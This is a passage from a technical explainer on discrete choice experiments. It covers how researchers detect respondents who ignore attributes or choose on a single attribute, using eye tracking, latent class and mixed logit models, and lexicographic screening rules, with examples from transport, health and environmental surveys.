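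Some participants' answers did not match their eye-tracking data. One participant did not look at a price in any of the 12 choices, but then named price as one of the two attributes they had considered. Four others said they had ignored sugar, although they gave it more than an average share of their attention.

The second case is easier to explain, because someone can read the sugar label, decide she doesn't mind the sugar and later say she ignored it. Balcombe and colleagues think people often use the question to say that an attribute had little value to them, which would also explain why the attributes they report ignoring have smaller weights but not zero. The person who never looked at prices may have guessed them from the rest of the basket, or may have given the answer a sensible shopper would give.

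Both measures still helped to explain the choices, and the best model used them together. The shrinkage factor was 0.38 for visual non-attendance and 0.65 for self-reports, so an attribute that a person both rarely looked at and claimed to have ignored had about a quarter of its usual weight. Setting the weight to zero for visual non-attenders fitted almost as well as estimating the factor, whereas doing so for self-reports had fitted far worse. Eye-tracking records seem to be better evidence of a near-zero weight than self-reports are. However, this comparison rests on six people, so the estimate of 0.38 is imprecise.

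A follow-up study, *Examining the Relationship Between Visual Attention and Stated Preferences* (Balcombe, Fraser and colleagues, 2017), also found that where people looked was a poor guide to what they said they had considered, according to *Investigating Consumer Preferences for Production Process Labeling Using Visual Attention Data* (Wei, Khachatryan and Rihn, 2019).

### How many glances count

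Two fixations in more than half of the tasks is a reasonable rule for the food baskets, but other rules are just as reasonable. Van Loo and colleagues tried six of them on 81 coffee buyers. Each person made eight choices between two packages of ground coffee, with the option of buying neither. The packages differed in price and in which of four labels they carried: organic, Fair Trade, Rainforest Alliance and carbon footprint.

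Some of the rules required two fixations, and others only one. Some classified a person once for the whole survey, and others classified them separately for each task. The two-fixation rules either added up the fixations on both packages or counted them separately for each package. A shopper who glances once at each price meets a two-fixation rule only if the glances are added up.

The researchers then estimated a separate weight for people whose gaze suggested they had ignored an attribute, as Hess and Hensher had done for people who said they had. For some of the labels, this weight was indistinguishable from zero, so those shoppers probably had ignored them. The weight for price was not zero under any of the six rules, so shoppers who had supposedly not looked at the price still responded to it.

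When shoppers responded to a price without a recorded look at it, the tracker or the analysis rules probably missed some glances. The analysis left out the first fixation in every task and any fixation shorter than 80 milliseconds, and a price can be read very quickly. A shopper might also read one from the corner of her eye. Guessing the price from the labels can't explain these responses, because in a well-designed experiment the labels are almost unrelated to the price, so a shopper who guessed would not respond to the real one.

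Krucien and others (2017), whose work Wei and colleagues summarise, found that preferences varied more with the amount of visual attention for attributes that are hard to process than for easy ones. If this holds, a single attention threshold will not suit all attributes.

### Looking and valuing

The food study gives little support for treating how much people look at an attribute as a measure of how much it matters to them. Participants looked at sugar labels almost twice as often as at saturated fat labels, but in the best model, all four nutrients had the same average weights. A change from amber to red mattered more to participants than a change from amber to green, yet they looked at red labels no more than green ones once the researchers allowed for how often each appeared. People who looked longer did not choose more consistently.

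Wei and colleagues found a similarly weak link when people could spend real money. They recorded the eye movements of 53 people in Florida who bid on garden plants, some with labels about neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that can harm bees. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid what the plant was worth to them. People whose first or last look fell on the insecticide label tended to bid less, so looking at a label can evidently go with rejecting a product as well as wanting it.

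The direction of causation between gaze and choice is also unclear. Wedel and colleagues note that people tend to look repeatedly at the option they end up choosing. They may be forming a preference or checking a decision they have already made, or looking at the option may make them like it more. In the auction, people who knew less about the insecticides or did less to help pollinators spent more time looking at the plant as a whole. Gaze is therefore endogenous in much the same way as self-reports, though people have less opportunity to adjust it to make themselves look good.

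A fixation shows that someone had the chance to read a piece of information, but not how they used it. A shopper may glance once at a £20 price, decide that she can afford any of the baskets, and then give price no further weight in her choice. An eye tracker would count her as having attended to price, though she might truthfully say that she ignored it. Records of how long raters spend reading AI answers have the same limitation.

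Eye tracking is more useful for finding attributes that people never looked at, if the threshold is low and the equipment is accurate. Even then, results from one survey may not apply to another. In *Visual attention and choice* (2015), gaze predicted choices better when the options had three attributes than when they had five. The studies are also small because most take place in a laboratory. The examples here had between 40 and 81 participants. Most existing surveys did not record gaze, and many never asked what people ignored, so researchers who want to correct them have to work from the choices alone.

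## Inferring ignored attributes from the choices alone

Someone who ignores cost is as likely to choose an option when it is expensive as when it is cheap, and this shows if she makes enough choices. Suppose each respondent sees ten pairs of options that differ only in cost, by €2. As in the earlier worked example, 70% have a cost weight of −1, so they pick the cheaper option 88% of the time. The other 30% ignore cost and pick the cheaper option half the time.

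Suppose a respondent picks the cheaper option in five of the ten tasks. The probability of doing that is 25% for someone who ignores cost and 0.3% for someone who considers it. Since 30% of respondents ignore cost and 70% consider it, the probability that she ignored it is 97%. If she had picked the cheaper option nine times, it would be 1%.

Researchers need several choices from each person to make this inference, because in any one of these tasks 77% of the sample picks the cheaper option, and the same would happen if everyone had a cost weight of −0.59. Most choice experiments collect several choices per person anyway. Researchers also have to estimate the shares and the weights, which are assumed known in this example.

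### Classes with some weights set to zero

The most common method is a latent class model, which gives each person a probability of belonging to each of several unobserved classes that weight the attributes differently. In *Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation*, Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues (2009) used one in which some classes give zero weight to the attributes they ignore. Economists call the standard version an equality-constrained latent class model because an attribute has the same weight in every class that considers it.

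With two attributes, there are four classes. The table uses the bus weights from the first section and shows how likely each class is to choose bus B, which takes ten minutes less than bus A and costs €1 more.

| Class | Time weight | Fare weight | Probability of choosing bus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers both | −0.1 | −0.5 | 62% |
| Ignores the fare | −0.1 | 0 | 73% |
| Ignores the time | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
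| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 50% |

To fit the model, the researcher lists every combination of considered and ignored attributes, as the table does. For each class, the logit formula gives the probability of each choice a person made, and multiplying these gives the probability of her whole series of choices. The researcher then averages over the classes according to their size:

$$L_n = \sum_{s=1}^{2^K} \pi_s \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(i_{nt}\mid \beta\circ\Lambda_s)$$

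Here $\pi_s$ is the share of people in class $s$, and $i_{nt}$ is the option that person $n$ chose in task $t$. The list $\Lambda_s$ has a one for each attribute the class considers and a zero for each it ignores, and $\circ$ multiplies each weight in $\beta$ by its one or zero. A computer searches for the weights and shares that make the whole sample's choices most probable.

With $K$ attributes there are $2^K$ classes, so six attributes give 64 classes. The model then has 63 free class shares to estimate on top of the six weights, and many of the shares will be close to zero. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) write in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* that most researchers avoid this by allowing people to ignore only some of the attributes.

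The model needs no follow-up questions, so it also works on old surveys, provided each person made several choices. In Scarpa's survey, which valued landscapes in Ireland, allowing for ignored attributes improved the model's fit. People tended to ignore two attributes, one of which was likely to be cost. An estimated 90% ignored cost, a share Hess and colleagues call staggering. A similar model by Campbell, Hensher and Scarpa (2011) estimated the share at 61% in another environmental survey.

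Malone and Lusk (2018) suggested a much smaller version as a routine diagnostic, and Hindsley and colleagues applied it to Sarasota Bay and the charter fishing trips. It keeps only two classes, people who considered every attribute and people who considered none, so it adds one parameter to the ordinary model and is easy to use. But a respondent who ignores only the cost fits neither class. If the other attributes guide her choices, the model will probably place her with the people who considered everything. A respondent who read every attribute but answered carelessly may be placed with the people who considered nothing. The diagnostic is therefore better at detecting random answers than at measuring how many people ignored a particular attribute.

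### One probability for each attribute

Hole found a way to keep all the classes without estimating a separate share for each. In *A discrete choice model with endogenous attribute attendance* (Hole, 2010), which appeared in a journal the following year, each attribute $k$ has one probability $a_k$ that a person considers it. The share of each class follows by multiplication:

$$\pi_s=\prod_{k=1}^{K} a_k^{\Lambda_{sk}}\,(1-a_k)^{1-\Lambda_{sk}}, \qquad a_k=\frac{e^{\gamma_k}}{1+e^{\gamma_k}}$$

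If 80% of passengers consider the time and, independently, 70% consider the fare, then 56% consider both, 24% only the time, 14% only the fare and 6% neither. The model is called endogenous because it estimates the decision to consider an attribute together with the choice itself. It needs the same data as before, but with five attributes it estimates five attendance parameters instead of 31 class shares.

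This approach assumes that people ignore attributes independently of one another, so someone who ignores the fare is no more likely than anyone else to ignore the time. Two studies from the section on biased weights give a rough check. In Li and Ando's prairie survey, 51% of respondents ignored cost and 25% ignored scope, so about 13% would ignore both if the two were independent. The estimate was 11%. In the Great Lakes survey, independence implies 10.5%, and the estimate was 11%.

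These surveys fit the assumption well, but they cover only two attributes. People who rush through tasks with six attributes probably skip several at once. Hess and colleagues adopted Hole's shortcut anyway, because it made the estimation more stable and worsened the fit only slightly.

Hole applied the model to 425 patients who chose between appointments with general practitioners. The model estimated that only 30% of them considered the cost and about 60% considered how many days they would have to wait. Among those who considered cost, its weight was eight times that in the ordinary logit model.

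In this survey, the estimated probability of considering whether the doctor was warm and friendly was 100%, but the weight of that attribute was indistinguishable from zero. Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013), in *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, point out that if an attribute's weight is zero, the data cannot determine how many people considered it. A person who considers an attribute and gives it no weight makes the same choices as a person who ignores it.

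The same paper extends the model by letting the probability of considering an attribute depend on facts about the person, including which attributes they said they ignored. The researchers asked 571 Norwegian doctors to make 12 choices between two medicines for the same patient. The estimated probability of having ignored the medicine's total cost was 3% among doctors who said they had considered it and 50% among those who said they had ignored it. The extended model uses self-reports as evidence without assuming they are accurate, and this improved the fit substantially.

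### Switches and thresholds

A Bayesian method that Gilbride, Allenby and Brazell proposed in 2006 gives each person a switch for each attribute. Her weight for the fare is

$$\beta_{nk} = \tau_{nk}\,b_{nk}$$

where $\tau_{nk}$ is 1 if she considers the fare and effectively 0 if she does not, and $b_{nk}$ is the weight she gives it when the switch is on. The researcher starts with rough assumptions about how often the switches are on and how the weights are distributed. A computer then draws switches that are plausible given the weights, then weights that are plausible given the switches, and repeats this thousands of times. If her fare switch is off in 80% of the draws, there is an 80% probability that she ignored the fare. Scarpa and colleagues used Bayesian attribute selection as their second method for the Irish landscapes.

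This method also needs several choices per person. It gives a result for each person and doesn't need a list of classes. But when someone has made only a few choices, their result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

In their 2010 study of Sydney drivers, whose self-reports the previous section discussed, Hess and Hensher also used each driver's choices to infer which attributes that driver had ignored. They began with a mixed logit model, in which the weights on attributes vary smoothly between people. The model describes the whole sample, but combining it with one driver's choices gives a range of plausible weights for that driver on each attribute. Hess and Hensher divided the standard deviation of this range by the absolute value of its mean to get the coefficient of variation, and took a value above 2 as a sign that the driver had ignored the attribute.

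If a driver's toll weight has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio of the standard deviation to the size of the mean is 0.4. This is below the cut-off of 2, so she counts as having considered the toll. A driver with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a ratio of 3 and counts as having ignored it. The ratio is easy to calculate once the mixed logit model has been fitted, but the cut-off is a convention. The ratio also rises when a person's choices contain little information, so a driver can exceed the cut-off because she answered too few questions.

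### People who care only a little

The respondent at the start of this section, who picked the cheaper option five times out of ten, could only have a cost weight of −1 or 0. Suppose she could also have a weight of −0.2. With that weight, she would pick the cheaper option 60% of the time, and the probability of her picking it exactly five times out of ten would be 20%. The probability is 25% for someone who ignores cost, so ten tasks hardly distinguish a weight of −0.2 from ignoring cost.

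Hess and colleagues argue that a class with a weight of zero for an attribute also includes people who care about it only a little. Imagine a sample in which nobody ignores cost, but half the people have a weight of −1 and half a weight of −0.2. A model with one common weight and one class at zero can reproduce both the average number of times people choose the cheaper option and how much that number varies between people. To do so, it has to put 26% of people in the class that ignores cost and give everyone else a weight of −0.77, even though nobody in the sample ignores cost or has that weight.

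Yoo (2012), in *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance*, raises the same concern. The classes approximate all the variation in taste that the model otherwise leaves out, so it is risky to treat their shares as the rates at which people ignore attributes.

Hess and colleagues tested their argument on three surveys: 368 rail and bus commuters in Britain, 996 British rail commuters, and 915 people who chose between flights for the Latin American airline LAN. They first kept two classes for each attribute but estimated both weights instead of setting one to zero. If many people ignored an attribute, the smaller weight should have been close to zero, but it was clearly different from zero for 13 of the 18 attributes in the three surveys. In the first survey, about half the commuters had a fare weight of −11.7 and the others had one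 of −0.85, which means the second group cared far less about fares but did not ignore them.

They then combined the zero-weight classes with a mixed logit model, so that an attribute's weight could vary among the people who considered it. Hole and colleagues did the same with the Norwegian doctors. The table compares estimates from models with one common weight and models with varying weights.

| Survey | Attribute | Estimated share ignoring it, common weight | Estimated share ignoring it, varying weights |
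|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| Rail and bus commuters | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail and bus commuters | Text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |
| Rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail commuters | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline passengers | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline passengers | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |
| Norwegian doctors | Total cost of the medicine | 37% | 8% |
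| Norwegian doctors | Patient's preference | 25% | 20% |

The estimates for fares, costs and crowding fell by more than half, as one would expect if nearly everyone cares about these things but to very different degrees. The estimates for wifi, text messages and refunds stayed high. Many passengers have no use for these extras, so it is plausible that a large group gives them zero weight.

Passengers who have no use for wifi give it zero weight because of their preferences, not because they are taking a shortcut. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) cite Heidenreich and others (2018), who warn that treating every zero weight as a failure to consider the attribute can distort estimates of benefits and the policy advice based on them.

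Hess and colleagues doubt that even the remaining 16% and 9% would ignore fares when buying a real ticket, and suspect that these figures are a product of the survey. People may also seem to ignore an attribute because the survey has too few tasks in which it could have changed their choice.

The earlier estimates that 40% of respondents in the prairie survey ignored only cost, and that 14% did so in the Great Lakes survey, come from equality-constrained models. So both are probably too high if the people who considered cost differed much in how strongly they cared about it.

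### Health workers in Ethiopia

Arora and colleagues report even larger drops. They asked 404 health workers in four regions of Ethiopia to choose between two jobs, with the option of staying in their current one. The jobs differed in salary, training, workload, management, the quality of the facility and the opportunity to improve people's health. Each worker completed seven tasks. The researchers used all 64 classes and estimated their shares with Hole's shortcut.

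Half of the sample were health extension workers, who provide basic care in their communities. With common weights, the model implied that 100% of them ignored salary, 83% ignored workload, and between 22% and 72% ignored each of the other four attributes. When the researchers let the weights vary, the estimate for workload fell to 68% and all the others, including salary, fell to zero.

The salary result is hard to interpret. The survey described salaries as 20% below average, average or 20% above average, without giving amounts. Health extension workers preferred a below-average salary to an average one, and did not clearly prefer an above-average salary to a below-average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that some people saw "20%" and assumed it meant 20% more.

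If so, the 100% may reflect confusion rather than inattention. In a model that gives salary the same weight for everyone, people who misread the salaries would make salary look nearly irrelevant, and the model could easily classify everyone as having ignored it. In a model that lets the weights vary, the same confusion would look like a preference for lower pay. The study shows that the estimate depends heavily on the model, but neither 100% nor 0% is a reliable figure for how many of these workers ignored salary.

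The 68% for workload is also very uncertain. The paper's standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 94%. The sample of 202 health extension workers and 1,413 choices was small for such a complicated model.

The other 202 respondents were midwives, other mid-level providers and 40 administrative staff. For them too, most estimates were much lower when weights could vary, though the paper's text and tables differ on which of the two groups ignored which attributes. Estimates for workload were high in both groups even in the more flexible model. According to the tables, they were 71% for the administrators and 88% for the providers.

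### Are varying weights enough?

Hess and colleagues note that the smooth distributions usually used in mixed logit models are unlikely to capture people who ignore an attribute. They are still tempted to drop the zeros and use a mixed logit model alone, partly because this avoids the infinite willingness to pay of people who ignore cost.

For the sample in which 70% of people have a cost weight of −1 and 30% have a weight of zero, a normal distribution with the same mean and spread peaks at −0.7, a weight that nobody has. It also implies that about 6% of people prefer to pay more. A lognormal distribution can rule out such people and allows many weights close to zero, but it still puts nobody at exactly zero.

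The next table shows how much zeros and varying weights each improve the model's fit. Each figure is the gain in log-likelihood of the full model, with both features, over a model that lacks one of them. Log-likelihood measures how probable the observed choices are under a model.

| Survey | Gain from letting weights vary | Gain from allowing zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus commuters | 176 | 10 |
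| Rail commuters | 211 | 46 |
| Airline passengers | 193 | 51 |
| Norwegian doctors | 77 | 15 |
| Ethiopian health extension workers | 79 | 6 |
| Other Ethiopian health workers | 81 | 10 |

Differences in taste account for far more of the fit than ignored attributes do, but allowing zeros still improved every model by more than chance would explain. The evidence for zeros is weakest in the last row, where they required eight extra parameters. Arora and colleagues report that a criterion with a heavy penalty for extra parameters favours the model without zeros in that case.

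*When Zeros Count* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz, 2022) describes a similar division in marketing. Most work there has focused on differences in consumers' preferences, while a newer line of research also lets consumers differ in which information they use. The fit of these six models supports including both kinds of difference.

A better fit does not prove that anyone has a weight of exactly zero. Allowing zero weights may improve the fit because the true distribution has more people near zero than a normal or lognormal curve allows. Separating these explanations requires a model that estimates the shape of the distribution from the data.

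Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, built such a model for data on how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled. The weights on time spent in a vehicle, walking, cycling and waiting could each take four values, which the model estimated. Combining these values with other differences between travellers gave 2,048 classes. The model was better than the mixed logit models at predicting choices that were not used for fitting.

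Waiting time had zero weight for one group, which made up 23% of travellers. For the other three kinds of time, even the lowest weight was distinguishable from zero. Vij and Krueger contrast this with the 90% rate of ignoring that Scarpa and colleagues found for cost, and agree with Hess and colleagues that high rates of ignoring are often artefacts of models that restrict the distribution of weights too much.

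Even the zero for waiting time depended on Vij and Krueger's assumption that nobody likes waiting. When they dropped this assumption, the same 23% appeared to like waiting slightly, as if they would pay $2 for an extra hour of it. A researcher who finds that absurd can conclude that these people ignored waiting time, but cannot conclude it from the choices alone.

The comparison with the 90% has a weakness, however. Vij and Krueger let the weights on time vary freely but not the weight on cost, so their model could not have found a group that ignored cost. The comparison supports the general argument about restrictive models but does not show how many people ignore prices.

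Whether people give time no weight or almost none may also matter less than the debate suggests. The group that cared least about time in a vehicle, 23% of travellers, would pay about 80 cents to save an hour. A transport planner would make almost the same decision if they had ignored travel time altogether. The difference matters more for cost, because economists calculate willingness to pay by dividing by the weight on cost.

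### Tests on simulated respondents

Nobody knows which attributes real respondents ignored, so testing directly whether these models identify the right people requires simulations, in which the researcher decides what each simulated respondent ignores. Mariel and colleagues ran simulations comparing people who ignored the same attribute in every task with people who ignored it in only some tasks. Models that worked from the choices alone succeeded only in the first case.

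Occasionally ignoring cost can look like a weak preference about cost. A respondent with a cost weight of −1 who ignores cost in a random half of the tasks where the options differ by €2 picks the cheaper option 69% of the time. So does a respondent who always considers cost but has a weight of −0.4. More tasks of the same kind would not distinguish the two respondents, because they behave identically in these tasks.

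Tasks with larger differences in cost would distinguish the person with the steady weight of −0.4 from the person who ignores cost half the time. If the cheaper option saves €10, the first picks it 98% of the time and the second only 75% of the time. Larger differences also separate people who care a little about cost from people who don't care at all. Someone with a weight of −0.2 picks the cheaper option 60% of the time when it saves €2, but 98% of the time when it saves €20.

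Researchers can therefore reduce the confusion by including some survey tasks in which even a weak preference should decide the choice, as long as the prices remain believable.

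## Choosing on a single attribute

In the previous section's models, a respondent could ignore some attributes but still combined the rest in a weighted sum. Some people may instead read every attribute but choose on only one, or rule options out one attribute at a time.

The example below has three buses. Their scores use the weights from the first section, −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro.

| Bus | Travel time | Fare | Weighted sum |
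|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | €6 | −4.0 |
| B | 30 minutes | €4 | −5.0 |
| C | 40 minutes | €1 | −4.5 |

A passenger who weighs time against money prefers bus A. A passenger who follows a lexicographic rule with time first also prefers A, because it is the fastest, and would look at the fares only if two buses were equally fast.

In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972, the passenger picks a requirement, such as a journey of no more than 30 minutes, and drops every bus that fails it. She repeats this with other requirements until one bus is left. In Tversky's model she picks each requirement at random, but is more likely to pick the more important ones. If her limits are 30 minutes and €5, the time limit removes C and the price limit removes A. She takes bus B whichever limit she applies first, although it has the lowest weighted sum of the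 three.

Another passenger refuses to pay more than €5 but otherwise weighs time against money. This cut-off removes A, and he takes C because it scores better than B. Swait proposed a softer version in 2001, in which people can exceed a cut-off but lose extra utility when they do:

$$V_j = -0.1\,\text{time}_j - 0.5\,\text{fare}_j - \delta\,\max(0,\ \text{fare}_j - 5)$$

With a penalty $\delta$ of 0.2 per euro above the limit, bus A scores −4.2 and is still the best. With a penalty of 0.8, it scores −4.8 and bus C becomes the best.

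Thresholds also matter for policy. Scott (2002), in *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, considers patients who benefit from a shorter wait only if the reduction reaches some minimum. A model with a constant weight on waiting time would wrongly predict that smaller reductions also benefit these patients.

### Why no weight is large enough

Suppose a passenger gives a euro a weight of 0.5 and a minute a weight of $b$. She takes the faster of two buses if the minutes it saves are worth more than the extra fare:

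$$b > \frac{0.5 \times \text{extra fare}}{\text{minutes saved}}$$

If the faster bus saves five minutes and costs €4 more, $b$ must be above 0.4. If it saves one minute, $b$ must be above 2, and if it saves one second, above 120. A strictly lexicographic passenger takes the faster bus in all these cases and any more extreme one, so no finite weight describes her. She also has no willingness to pay in the usual sense, because no discount would make up for a slower journey. Scott notes that no utility function at all can represent such an ordering.

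A weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic rule when a survey shows only a few levels of each attribute. If the smallest time difference is five minutes and the largest fare difference is €4, every weight above 0.4 predicts that she takes the faster bus each time. Kohli and Jedidi (2007) worked out when this is possible. With three yes-or-no features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because the first feature outweighs the other two together and the second outweighs the third.

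A logit model fitted to this passenger's choices alone would give no finite estimate of the time weight, because a larger weight always makes her choices more probable. In a whole sample, the estimate stays finite because some people sometimes take the slower bus.

### Counting people who always choose the best level

The usual test for a lexicographic rule counts the people who chose the best level of one attribute in every task. This counts too many, because it includes people who weigh the attributes against each other but were never offered a trade they would refuse. For example, a traveller who values an hour at £20 will always take the faster trip if it never costs more than £10 extra per hour saved.

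Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, explain what a researcher can learn from a traveller who always chooses the faster trip. In a survey with only time and cost, each task sets a price for time, which is the extra cost of the faster trip divided by the time it saves. Suppose the tasks set prices of £4, £6, £8 and £10 an hour. A traveller who pays the first two prices and refuses the others values an hour at between £6 and £8. A traveller who pays all four may value an hour at £11 or £100, or she may never have considered the cost, and her answers would be the same in each case.

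Chance adds to the number of people who seem to choose on a single attribute. A person who takes the faster trip with probability 80% in each task will take it every time in 17% of eight-task surveys and 3% of sixteen-task surveys. In *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, Rouwendal and Blaeij show that the ordinary logit model is compatible with choices that only seem lexicographic.

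The test works even less well with more attributes. The more expensive trip may also run less often, so someone who always takes the cheaper one may have more than one reason. If two trips cost the same, a person who always picks the lowest price has to choose based on another attribute.

A common survey design makes the problem worse. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, analysed three Norwegian surveys whose levels mostly ranged from 25% below to 25% above those of the respondent's usual trip. For someone whose trip takes 30 minutes and costs €2, the times are 22.5, 30 and 37.5 minutes and the fares are €1.50, €2 and €2.50. With these levels, the highest possible price for saving time is €1 for 7.5 minutes, or €8 an hour. Someone with a short, cheap commute like this who values time at more than €8 an hour would always choose the faster option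 and so look lexicographic.

### How many people answer this way, and why

The table gives shares from four studies, three of which were mentioned earlier. The fourth, *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* (van de Kaa, 2017), analysed the answers of 7,147 Dutch travellers. The Norwegian figures are ranges because respondents answered several blocks of six or nine tasks.

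| Study | People | Always chose the best level of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | Parents choosing out-of-hours medical care | Whether the doctor seemed to listen | 58% |
| Killi and colleagues | Norwegian car commuters | Travel time | 17–22% |
| Killi and colleagues | Public transport passengers in Oslo | Price | 14–24% |
| Killi and colleagues | Car users in Tønsberg, Norway | Parking fee | 38% |
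| Hess and colleagues | Danish travellers | Cost | 16% |
| Hess and colleagues | Danish travellers | Travel time | 6% |
| Hess and colleagues | Australian commuters, first survey | Toll | 12% |
| Hess and colleagues | Australian commuters, second survey | Toll | 41% |
| van de Kaa | Dutch travellers | Travel time | 9% |
| van de Kaa | Dutch travellers | Cost | 2% |

These shares depend a lot on the definition. Some parents always chose the doctor who seemed to listen but did not rank listening as the most important attribute. With a stricter definition, Scott put the share of people with any dominant preference at 45%. In Oslo, 26% to 33% of passengers chose on one attribute throughout a block of tasks, but this fell to between 9% and 18% when the researchers counted only answers marked "definitely". Only 5.8% chose the lowest price in all three blocks.

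People may choose based on one attribute to save effort, because nothing else in the survey could outweigh it for them, or because they refuse on principle to trade it. Sælensminde (2006) and other economists have asked whether such answers reveal genuine lexicographic preferences. According to Killi and colleagues, researchers have linked these preferences to basic needs and the environment, so they are unlikely to appear in a choice between two commutes.

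The direction of the bias depends on why a person chooses on one attribute. A man who values an hour at £5 but always takes the faster trip to save the effort of comparing makes time look more valuable than it is to him. The traveller who values an hour at £20 may pull the estimate below her true value, because she never had the chance to pay more than £10 to save an hour.

Killi and colleagues think that strong preferences and narrow ranges explain most of the Norwegian answers. Before choosing, respondents rated how important the difference between each attribute's best and worst levels was to them. Among the car commuters, 77% of the lexicographic answers came from people who had called the difference in their deciding attribute "very important", compared with 42% among the others. People with higher incomes were more likely to choose on time alone, and in Oslo people with lower incomes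 were more likely to choose on price alone.

Only 36% of the lexicographic car commuters, and 10% of the lexicographic passengers in Oslo, said afterwards that a single attribute had decided their choices. Few of these respondents said they had done this to make the task easier. However, people may not know or admit that they took a shortcut, and the study does not rule out some simplification in the first block of tasks, while respondents were still learning. Scott found that the complexity of the choices and people's past experiences both influenced whether they chose on a single attribute.

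The Dutch data allow a sharper test of whether people who always chose the fastest trip were ignoring cost. Someone who truly ignores cost should do so at any income, so van de Kaa reasoned that the share of such people should be about the same among rich and poor. Instead, the share who always chose the fastest trip rose with income, and the trend line reached zero at an income of zero. The share was also higher in 1997 than in 1988. The survey used the same guilder prices in both years, but inflation had made them about 20% lower in real terms by 1997. This is what one would expect if people were weighing the cost.

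This evidence is good but not decisive. Use of the shortcut could also rise with income, because a rich traveller who wants to save effort has more reason than a poor one to settle on "always take the fastest". The Dutch tasks were very simple, with two trips and two attributes, and van de Kaa recommends repeating the analysis on more complicated surveys.

### Always choosing the same position or label

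Some respondents choose the same option every time, such as the left-hand one or "car". Economists call this non-trading, and it does not necessarily mean that the respondent is choosing on a single listed attribute. When the options have no labels and the researcher varies which one is faster, a person who always picks the left-hand option is probably not reading them. Always choosing the same position is rare in the simple surveys: about 1% of the Danish respondents did so, and none of the 7,147 Dutch travellers did.

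Labels make non-trading much more common. In 1994, researchers asked 296 travellers in South Yorkshire to choose between their usual car or bus and a planned tram. Hess and colleagues report that 35% chose the same kind of transport in all twelve tasks. Among car users, 46% always chose the car. Some may have preferred their car to any tram on offer, and others may have been bored. Many respondents had complained about noise from the tram's construction, so some may have rejected the tram in protest.

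These people mostly affect the constant that the model adds for each label to capture, for example, a general liking for cars. But any of their behaviour that the constant does not absorb affects the weights. Among the car users, leaving out all non-traders nearly doubled the estimated value of an hour on the tram, from £2.06 to £3.95, though both estimates were very imprecise.

A recent Swiss experiment on train and bus fares seems more reassuring. In *Does fare communication format matter?* (Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel, 2026), 122 of 1,082 respondents (11.3%) picked the same option in all eight tasks. Excluding them barely changed the main results. The price weight, for example, moved from −0.0891 to −0.0878.

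This may be because the model used only the 6,528 tasks, out of 8,656, in which respondents chose trip A or trip B rather than "neither". If all 122 people had picked trips without regard to the attributes, leaving them out should have improved the log-likelihood by around 680. It improved by 181, about as much as expected from 33 such people. Most of the 122 had therefore probably answered "neither" every time and were never in the estimates. They may have disliked both trips, so their answers are weak evidence that they ignored any attributes.

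### Models that infer the rule

Researchers can also fit a model of the rule itself instead of counting patterns. In Gilbride and Allenby's (2004) two-stage model, options that fail a person's screening rule have no chance of being chosen, and a logit model describes the choice among the rest. If the passenger has a fare limit of €5, she rules out bus A and picks C with probability 62% and B with probability 38%. Without the limit, she would pick A about half the time.

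The model estimates the limits and the weights from each person's choices. It allows for people who require an option to pass every test, people who require it to pass at least one, and people who screen on the weighted sum. In a survey about cameras, Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 92% of respondents screened on one or more attributes.

Yee and others (2007) looked for the order in which each person applied her criteria. The best order is the one that contradicts the fewest of her answers, but ten criteria have 3.6 million possible orders. The researchers found the best order for small sets of criteria first and built up from there, which left only 1,024 sets to consider. They tested the method on 339 people's choices of smartphones and on a second survey about computers. For most respondents, it predicted new choices at least as well as the compensatory models.

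Kohli and Jedidi also studied choices between computers. About two thirds of their subjects followed some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five followed the standard version, which compares options on one whole attribute after another.

These results seem to conflict with the Dutch ones, but the tasks differed. Screening saves a lot of effort when someone chooses among many computers with many features, and very little when she compares two trips on time and cost. An ordinary weighted sum exactly reproduced all twelve choices of 31% of the Dutch travellers, and the share rose to 67% once van de Kaa let losses of time or money count for more than equal gains. Adding lexicographic and threshold rules explained hardly any more.

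Compensatory and lexicographic models often fit about equally well because each can reproduce the other's predictions. With the weights of 4, 2 and 1, a compensatory model makes the same predictions as a lexicographic one. Yee and his co-authors therefore also compared their method with compensatory models whose weights they had restricted so that no single feature could dominate. A good fit for a weighted sum is weak evidence that people traded one feature off against another, unless the weights are close enough together for such trades to occur.

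The same ambiguity can arise when people rate AI answers. One rater might reject any answer with a factual error, while another might strongly dislike errors but weigh them against other qualities. If one answer in each pair contains an error and the two are otherwise similar, both raters will choose the same answers. To tell the raters apart, a researcher would need pairs in which the answer with a small error is far better in every other way.

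A time weight just above 0.4 and a strict lexicographic rule predict the same choice whenever two buses differ by at least five minutes and at most €4, but their predictions can differ greatly outside the survey. If a new express bus saves five minutes and costs €20 more, the weighted sum predicts that almost nobody will take it, while the lexicographic rule predicts that everyone will.

### Should researchers delete these respondents?

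Some researchers remove people who seem lexicographic or inconsistent before they fit a model. The Danish survey shows how much this can matter. In the table, respondents are inconsistent if they paid one price for an hour in one task but refused a lower price in another.

| Respondents kept | Number | Estimated value of an hour (Danish kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,197 | 37.92 |
| All except those who always chose the cheapest trip | 1,848 | 56.12 |
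| All except those who always chose the fastest trip | 2,072 | 28.32 |
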